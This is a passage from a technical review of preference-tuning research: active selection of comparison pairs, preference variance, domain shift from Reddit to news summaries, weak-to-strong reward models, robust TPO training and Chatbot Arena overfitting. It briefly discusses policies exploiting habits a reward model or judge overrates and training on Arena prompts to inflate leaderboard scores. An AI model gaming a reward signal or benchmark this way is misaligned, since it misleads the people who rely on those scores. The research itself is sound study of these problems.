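The figures for random choice in the first row are consistent with two runs that barely changed and one that lost about 28 points. If every large loss in the table comes from a single collapsed run, random choice collapsed in 6 of its 81 runs and active selection in 3 of 81. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The paper's discussion says active selection reduces variance in fragile settings, but its abstract reports no significant reduction.

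Selection could still plausibly reduce variance without raising the average win rate, because chance differences between batches can compound in online training. If one batch happens to reward a habit that the judge overrates, the policy's responses show that habit more often, and the next batch contains more of it. A rule that picks similar pairs in every run would make this compounding less likely, but it wouldn't raise the average if the policy learns just as much from random pairs.

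The low weight on confirmed pairs could have the same effect, since smaller updates keep the policy closer to its starting point. On harmlessness, with GPT-5-mini as judge, the active arm had better benchmark accuracy but a lower win rate for all three models. A policy that had trained less might show the same pattern. Comparing the two arms at equal KL divergence would test this explanation.

### ActiveUltraFeedback: choosing among thirty models' responses

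The best results for active selection come from a setup with much more varied candidates. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) kept every prompt and chose which two responses to compare. For each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, 30 open models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters each wrote one response. A reward model with 20 small output networks scored the responses, and disagreement among the networks gave each score an upper and a lower bound. A large Qwen model judged the two selected responses, and the reward model trained on the new labels after every 64 prompts.

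Suppose three responses have reward ranges of 2 to 3 (A), 1.5 to 3.5 (B) and −1 to 0 (C). A rule called InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, which is A and B, because A's chance of winning could be anywhere from 18% to 82%. DeltaUCB, one of two new rules, picks the pair in which one response has the highest possible chance of winning. This is B and C, because B's chance of beating C could be as high as 99%. The other new rule, DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling), draws a random reward for each response from its range and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. An older rule, DTS, picks the response with the highest reward both times, so it tends to compare two strong responses.

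Melikidze and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 checkpoint with DPO on each resulting dataset. Quality is the judge's score from 1 to 5, and gain is the average number of points gained across four benchmarks.

| How the pair was chosen | Winner's quality | Loser's quality | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 |
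| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, no labels | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better model than training on 60,000 random pairs, hence the claim that one-sixth of the labels can be enough. The advantage is much larger than random variation would explain, although repeating the selection with five random seeds gave slightly lower average gains of 11.4 and 10.1 points. A large part of the advantage comes from AlpacaEval 2.0. Without that benchmark, DRTS gains 8.3 points and random choice gains 3.6.

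InfoMax and DTS did worse than random choice, which supports Oh and colleagues' finding that selecting for uncertainty can fail. Choosing pairs with a large difference in quality worked. For DPO, such pairs need no labels, as the last row shows and as delta learning would predict. But when used to train a separate reward model, the unlabelled Qwen pairs raised its score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by only 10.0 points, compared with 27.8 for random pairs and 33.9 for DeltaUCB. The new rules are therefore more useful to a developer who wants one dataset for both DPO and reward modelling.

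The gains also depend on having bad responses to choose from. In a separate test of DRTS, the gain was 11.2 points with the full pool of models, 9.0 with the five largest and five smallest, and only 1.7 with the 15 largest.

The training loss matters too. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, gained 16.6 points from random pairs and 18.1 from DRTS pairs, with a standard deviation across seeds of about 1.5. Switching from DPO to SimPO on random pairs therefore improved results more than switching from random to DRTS pairs did under DPO.

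Active selection also does not save computation. Writing all 30 responses to every prompt took about 600 GPU-hours, and judging them took another 600. Random choice needs only two responses per prompt, so writing and judging a full random dataset would take about 80 GPU-hours. Active selection on one-sixth of the prompts would take about 112, nearly all of it spent writing responses that nobody labels. The extra computation is worthwhile when labels are expensive, as they are when experts provide them.

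### Preference variance: prompts with clear differences

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, apply a similar idea to prompts. The starting model writes five responses to each prompt, and a reward model gives the probability that each response beats each of the others. Preference variance is the average squared distance of these probabilities from one half, so it can be at most 0.25. For example, three responses with rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 have a preference variance of about 0.001, while rewards of 0, 2 and 4 give about 0.17.

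The preference-variance experiments used two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each trained on prompts from UltraFeedback and from Chatbot Arena. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response was the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. In all four combinations of model and dataset, training on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance gave a better length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 than training on a random half, by 0.2 to 3.4 points. These gains are much smaller than those of DRTS, perhaps because the random half also paired the best response with the worst, which already gave the model clear differences to learn from.

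Another experiment used UltraFeedback's stored responses and labels. Training on the top 10% of prompts gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.3%, against 32.5% for the full dataset. The paper describes these labels as human, but a language model produced them. The experiment also had no random 10% for comparison, so a shorter training run could explain the gain.

The theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. Guo and colleagues state that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance, computed from the policy's implicit reward. Taken literally, this bound can't hold at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference policy. Every implicit reward is then 0, so the preference variance is 0 and the bound requires a gradient of 0, yet DPO does take a first step.

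A second theorem uses the reward model's scores instead and adds several error terms. One is six times the total variation distance (which ranges from 0 to 1) between response pairs from the current policy and those from the starting policy. Once that distance passes about 0.04, the term exceeds the largest possible preference variance. In theory, then, a score computed before training soon becomes uninformative as the policy changes.

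### CoAct: 300 labels per round

Selecting pairs by uncertainty does better on questions with known answers. In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) trained models on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and physics (WebInstruct). The policy generated eight responses to each question. A response with the most common answer was then paired with one that had the least common answer, and provisionally labeled the winner. In each of four rounds, GPT-5 checked 300 of these pairs against the correct answers.

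CoAct requests labels for questions where the eight answers agree least, and for high-agreement questions that look unlike those already verified. It also trains on the remaining high-agreement pairs without checking them, and on new questions the model generates. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3-8B after four rounds.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
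| Selected labels only | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Selected labels, unchecked pairs and new questions | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

On GSM8K and MATH, most of the improvement over labelling randomly chosen examples came from the extra unlabelled data rather than from the choice of what to label.

The comparison also included a rule that combines entropy with uncertainty about the preference, similar to the one Oh and colleagues tested. It beat random choice in five of six combinations of model and subject, by up to 8.4 points. The smaller budget may explain this, since each label can add more when there are only 1,200. Using answers that are simply right or wrong may also have helped, since they leave less for a policy to exploit. But differences of a few points mean little here, because Llama-3-8B's accuracy in physics under random selection varied between 4.7% and 9.6% from round to round.

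Selection also needs room for improvement. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, all five methods ended within 1.3 points of one another, at around 94%.

### Fixed data and fresh candidates

The four studies differ in so many respects that their results don't contradict one another directly.

| Study | What the rule selects | Who writes the candidates | Random baseline | Who labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Prompts, then pairs | The policy in training | Random pairs of its responses | Reward models or GPT-5 models |
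| Melikidze and colleagues | Pairs | 30 other models | Two random responses to each prompt | A Qwen model |
| Guo and colleagues | Prompts | The starting policy | Random half of the prompts, best response against worst | A reward model |
| Xu and colleagues | Questions | The policy at each round | Random pairs, same number of labels | GPT-5 with correct answers |

Selection is likely to matter more when the data are fixed, because a stored dataset from many models contains mislabelled pairs, near-ties and text unlike the policy's own, which a good selection rule can skip. Responses from one policy are more alike, as were the responses in the pool of large models where DRTS gained little.

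Random sampling from the policy also turns up common faults without active selection. If 1% of responses have a fault, a batch of 64 random pairs has a 72% chance of including at least one of them, and if training doesn't remove the fault, it will appear again in later batches.

This reasoning doesn't extend to rare prompts. Even in online training, the prompts usually come from a fixed pool, and the policy can't add kinds of prompts that the sample missed. All four studies report averages over test prompts, so none of them tests whether active selection prevents the worst-prompt failure described in the previous section.

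In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) provide the closest test of fixed against fresh data. They selected 6,000 pairs, a tenth of the dataset, from UltraFeedback's stored responses and from a second version in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written all the responses. Their rule favours pairs in which a reward model and a small DPO-trained model both score the labelled winner well above the other response. Because the rule needs labelled pairs, it can clean a dataset but does not reduce the amount of labelling. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

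| Policy | Who wrote the responses | Random 6,000 | Selected 6,000 | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Many models | 22.7% | 30.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | The policy itself, before training | 31.5% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3-8B base | Many models | 12.3% | 19.5% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3-8B base | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.6% | 21.7% | 19.9% |

For the Instruct model, active selection beat random choice by 7.3 points on stored responses and by 4.9 points on the model's own responses. The smaller gain on its own responses is as expected, but the evidence is weak because the base model's gains also differed between datasets, by 2.9 points, even though both datasets came from other models. The source of the responses mattered more than selection. Random pairs of the Instruct model's own responses beat the selected stored pairs, although the pairs of its own responses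 also had a different labeller and always paired the best of five responses with the worst.

Deng and colleagues also applied their rule to online training, keeping 5,000 of 20,000 fresh pairs in each of three rounds. The Instruct model's final win rate was 48.5%, compared with 44.5% when it trained on every pair. Selection may help with fresh responses too, but the experiment had no comparison run with 5,000 random pairs, so the gain might have come from training on fewer pairs.

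## Trained on one kind of prompt, tested on another

Choosing which prompts to label already makes the training sample differ from the pool it came from. The shift is larger when people use a model for something its dataset never covered, such as summarising news after training on Reddit posts. Much of the research so far addresses shift by collecting fresh responses, which may help little in that case.

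### Prompts, responses and labellers

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, split the probability of a labelled comparison into three factors:

P(x) · P(y₁, y₂ | x) · P(label | x, y₁, y₂)

Prompt shift changes the first factor, so the model faces different prompts, but people would judge any given pair as before. Response shift changes the second factor, and happens when tuning moves a policy away from the stored responses. Labeller shift changes the third, so the same two responses to the same prompt get a different verdict.

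Suppose labellers prefer casual summaries of Reddit posts to formal ones 80% of the time. Suppose also that no summary in the dataset ends in a question, that the reward model overrates summaries that do, and that the tuned policy writes them half the time. Having labellers judge the tuned policy's new responses to the same posts corrects this response shift, because they reject the summaries that end in questions and further training stops the policy from writing them.

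Next, the policy has to summarise news articles. The same labellers would prefer the formal style for these 80% of the time, so the policy's casual summaries win only 20% of comparisons. Collecting more fresh responses to Reddit posts would only give the developer a more precise estimate of how often people prefer casual summaries of posts. Fresh summaries of news articles wouldn't help either if they were scored by a reward model fitted to the Reddit labels. The developer needs evidence about what people want from news summaries.

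Finally, suppose the prompts are still Reddit posts, but the new readers prefer formal summaries while the original labellers prefer casual ones. If the original labellers judge new responses, they will keep choosing the casual ones, so only the new readers, or people who share their taste, can provide the labels needed.

A KL penalty doesn't repair prompt shift either, because it leaves the prompt factor in the reward-shift bound described earlier unchanged.

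### From Reddit posts to news articles

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested them on new Reddit posts and on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They started from pretrained models that had not learned to follow instructions. GPT-5-nano compared each model-written summary with a human-written one.

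They tested DPO, PPO, GRPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable. ORPO trains the model to imitate the preferred responses, with an added preference term and no reference policy. The table shows win rates for Llama-3.1-8B trained only on Reddit data.

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap | Gain on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 | – |
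| Imitation only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 | 20.1 |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 | 19.3 |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 | 35.1 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 | 42.1 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 | 42.8 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 | 43.7 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialise too much in the training domain, while GRPO avoids this. The news scores don't support that conclusion, although the gaps seem to. DPO, GRPO and PPO are within 2 points of one another on news, and DPO has the largest gap of the three because it did so much better on Reddit. PPO's gap is negative partly because PPO left the model worse on Reddit than imitation alone did.

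The gap is also a poor measure of the effect of tuning, because it was already 29 points for the untrained model. DPO on Reddit data raised the win rate by 45 points on Reddit and 42 on news, so nearly all of the improvement carried over to news. Some of that improvement probably came from learning to write a summary at all.

The results for OLMo-3-7B are better evidence that tuning can create a gap. The untrained model had a gap of only 2.6 points. After it was trained to imitate news summaries and then trained with DPO on the Reddit comparisons, its win rate was 91.0% on Reddit and 60.4% on news, though the news rate had risen from 39.1%.

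In a second test, Karouzos and colleagues trained models on engineering questions and tested them on cooking questions, both from Reddit forums, and found almost no gap. This was partly because of the judge's instructions. Models trained on engineers' answers tended to explain cooking in terms of heat and fat, and the judge rated that as helpful. The researchers then instructed the judge to expect ordinary kitchen language and penalise engineering jargon. The win rate of DPO trained on engineering data fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while that of DPO trained on model-written cooking answers rose from 75.5% to 79.0%. The prompts and policies were the same, so these changes show the effect of a small labeller shift alone.

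### Letting a larger model supply the target data

Pseudo-labelling was the most effective remedy. The teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote up to three summaries of each news article. Each was paired with the article's original human-written summary, and the teacher's version was treated as the preferred response. Nobody compared the two to decide which was better, so the method resembles delta learning more than labelling.

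The gain could come from the teacher's skill or from training on news. To separate these two explanations, Karouzos and colleagues also had the teacher summarise the Reddit posts. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's win rates on news.

| Training data | Imitation | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original Reddit data | 36.1% | 58.1% |
| Teacher's summaries of Reddit posts | 44.2% | 62.9% |
| Teacher's summaries of news | 83.4% | 78.5% |
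| A tenth of the teacher's news data | 83.7% | 77.1% |

For DPO, the teacher's skill added 4.8 points, and switching to news prompts added another 15.6. News prompts added 39 points in the imitation column, which is the cleaner comparison because the same teacher wrote all the training text and there were no rejected responses. The full news dataset was larger than the Reddit one, but a tenth of it worked just as well, so size can't explain the difference.

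These win rates probably overstate the benefit to readers. GPT-5-nano chose the teacher's summary over the original in 96.5% of 200 pairs, so a policy that copied the teacher was very likely to beat the same kind of summary when GPT-5-nano was again the judge. People checked the judge's decisions only on the question-answering task.

DPO on the teacher's news data also made the summaries less varied. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each article and measured how much their meanings differed, where 0 means identical. The score was 0.46 after imitation of Reddit summaries, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit data, and 0.07 after DPO on the teacher's news data. A low score isn't bad in itself, because good summaries of one article should agree on the facts, but the style had become uniform too. About 10% of the summaries followed a fixed pattern that began "The article discusses", compared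 with 10.5% of the teacher's summaries and 0.2% of human-written ones.

GRPO kept more variety, with a score of 0.25, and had a news win rate of 80.2% when its reward model was trained on the teacher's pairs. Another option needed no preference data for news. The model was trained to imitate human-written summaries of news, then of Reddit posts, before running DPO on the Reddit comparisons, which raised the news win rate to 65.6%.

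In a safety test, the source prompts asked for help with cybercrime and the target prompts concerned violence and physical harm. GRPO with a reward model trained on the cybercrime comparisons produced safe answers to only 43.9% of cybercrime prompts and 39.5% of violence prompts. The problem was mostly in learning from the source data, not in transfer. With the teacher's data for violence prompts, the figures were 99.8% and 95.6%. The choice of loss still mattered. For OLMo, imitating the teacher produced safe answers to 95.6% of violence prompts, but adding DPO on the same data reduced that to 63.1%.

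### Reward models moved between datasets

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models instead of policies. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They trained a model with 1 to 2 billion parameters on half of a preference dataset, used it to label the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those labels. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tested each reward model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and from the other two in its category.

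A Llama reward model trained this way on HelpSteer3, a set of human judgements, ranked 75.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs correctly but only 54.4% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, barely better than guessing. The same large model reached 61.0% on Anthropic's pairs when trained on HelpSteer3's original labels and 72.6% when trained on Anthropic's own labels. Changing datasets accounted for 11.7 points of the 18.2-point shortfall from 72.6%, and the weak labels for 6.6. Averaged over all the transfers, changing datasets lowered accuracy by 5.2 points and weak labels by 1.2.

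Worse results on a new dataset may not be due to its prompts alone, because the datasets also differ in response length and in how preferences were collected. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens and its preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic's dataset. Several annotators graded each HelpSteer3 pair, while Anthropic's labellers made a single choice between two replies. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings on several criteria.

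A cross-dataset test changes the prompts, responses and labelling rules together, so the loss might come from any one of them or from a combination. To isolate the effect of the labelling rules, researchers would have to relabel Anthropic's pairs by HelpSteer3's rules. To isolate the effect of the prompts, they would need the same models to answer both sets and the same labellers to judge the responses. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't separate these causes.

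Training on a different dataset can even improve accuracy. A Llama model trained on the original labels of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, correctly ranked 89.3% of that dataset's held-out pairs. One trained on RAIL, a smaller dataset with different safety criteria, correctly ranked 96.5% of them. Accuracy evidently depends on how clear the training labels are as well as how closely they match the test data.

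To improve transfer, Le and colleagues penalize the larger model when its internal representations of responses move away from those it had before training. Their method, ANCHOR, cut the average accuracy lost to weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2, but the 5.2 points lost to changing datasets remained. For the HelpSteer3 model, accuracy on Anthropic's pairs rose to 61.2%, about the same as with the original labels. With a Qwen model, accuracy on the same transfer fell from 59.4% to 56.8%.

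### Training for the worst nearby distribution

A developer who can't collect data from the target domain can try to prepare for a range of possible shifts. Distributionally robust training chooses the policy π that minimises

the maximum, over all distributions Q with D(Q, P) ≤ τ, of π's average loss on data from Q

Here P is the training distribution, D measures the distance between distributions, and the radius τ sets how large a shift to guard against.

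Suppose 90% of the training data concern Reddit and 10% concern news. Policy A has a loss of 0.3 on Reddit and 0.9 on news, while policy B has a loss of 0.5 on both. Ordinary training selects A, whose average loss is 0.36. If Q may move up to 30 percentage points of probability from Reddit to news, A's worst-case average loss is 0.54, compared with 0.5 for B, so robust training selects B. B has a lower average loss than A only if news makes up more than a third of the prompts in use. If the mixture never changes, B's average loss is 0.14 higher than A's.

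Jian and Yang's TPO (tri-level preference optimization) guards against three shifts, each with its own radius. The first part gives more weight to groups of examples with high losses. The second moves the numerical representation of each prompt in the direction that most increases the loss. The third assumes that up to a fraction τ of the labels could be flipped. TPO doesn't address response shift, because it leaves the stored response pairs unchanged.

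The third part has a simple formula. Let m be the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The DPO loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), and flipping the label changes it to log(1 + exp(m)), which is larger by exactly m. The worst-case loss is therefore

−log σ(m) + τ · max(m, 0)

For τ below one half, the loss is lowest at m = log((1 − τ)/τ). With τ = 0.05, the best margin is 2.9, where the policy gives the stored label a 95% chance. A larger margin increases the loss, even for a pair everyone would agree on. For positive margins, the formula is the same as softening every label equally, which did worse than plain DPO in the DP3O experiment.

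Jian and Yang tested TPO on continuations of short emotional texts. The training labels came from a reward that gave fear a weight of 0.8 and anger 0.2. One shifted test evened out the sizes of six groups, another replaced at most one word of a prompt with a synonym, a third reversed the weights on fear and anger, and the fourth combined all three changes. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, and the shifted columns are averages over the four tests.

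| Model | DPO, no shift | TPO, no shift | DPO, shifted | TPO, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 86.9 | 87.0 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.6 | 79.7 | 76.1 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88.8 | 90.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.2 | 90.6 | 84.0 | 89.2 |

TPO did better throughout, but for the Llama models it helped no more under shift than without it, so the gain may have little to do with robustness. The Qwen results fit the theory better. The shifts were also mild. DPO lost at most 4.3 points on average, and changing one word is very different from moving from Reddit posts to news articles. All the figures measure how well a policy ranks given pairs, which can be a poor guide to what it writes.

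Robust training can lower accuracy when there is no shift, as it did with two older methods. Llama-3.2-1B ranked 84.2% of unshifted pairs correctly with Dr.DPO and 87.5% with WDPO, against 88.8% with plain DPO. Neither method helped under shift, where both had lower average accuracy than DPO in all four tests. TPO lost no accuracy on unshifted pairs, but it added about 15 minutes to a training run on UltraFeedback with the same model, and too large a label radius reduced its accuracy.

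Choosing the radii is harder. Jian and Yang picked the values that gave the best accuracy on unshifted validation data. This can show which radii don't reduce accuracy on current data, but not how much future prompts or labellers will differ from current ones.

### Training prompts that resemble the test

Developers can sometimes do the opposite and train on prompts much like those in the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this for Chatbot Arena, whose public votes also produce an influential ranking of models. Companies whose models appear there often receive many of its prompts. In one sample, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025.

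To estimate the value of such data, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere on three equal-sized mixtures of Arena data and Cohere's own instruction data, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70%. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, 500 difficult prompts from the same website, and used GPT-4o to compare the answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

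| Share of Arena data | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and most of the gain came with the first 30%. Singh and colleagues didn't tune the training settings, so they regard this as a conservative estimate of what a company could gain.

The experiment shows that training on data from the Arena can greatly improve results on Arena-like prompts. It doesn't show that matching the prompts caused the improvement, because the Arena data also had different responses, which may have been better than those they replaced. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, so it isn't direct evidence about preference tuning.

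Singh and colleagues infer from the flat MMLU scores that the gains are specific to the Arena. The flat scores are weak evidence for this, because a model can learn to write much better answers without learning more academic facts. A better test would use open-ended prompts from another source, such as a company's own customers. If those customers ask the same kinds of questions as Arena visitors, the improvement is real for them, even though the gains make the leaderboard a worse guide for everyone else.

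Even when training prompts closely match test prompts, the match doesn't last. Russian prompts grew from 1% of the Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, while the English share fell from over 80% to nearly half by January 2025. A model tuned to the Arena's 2023 prompts would have faced a prompt shift on the same website less than two years later.
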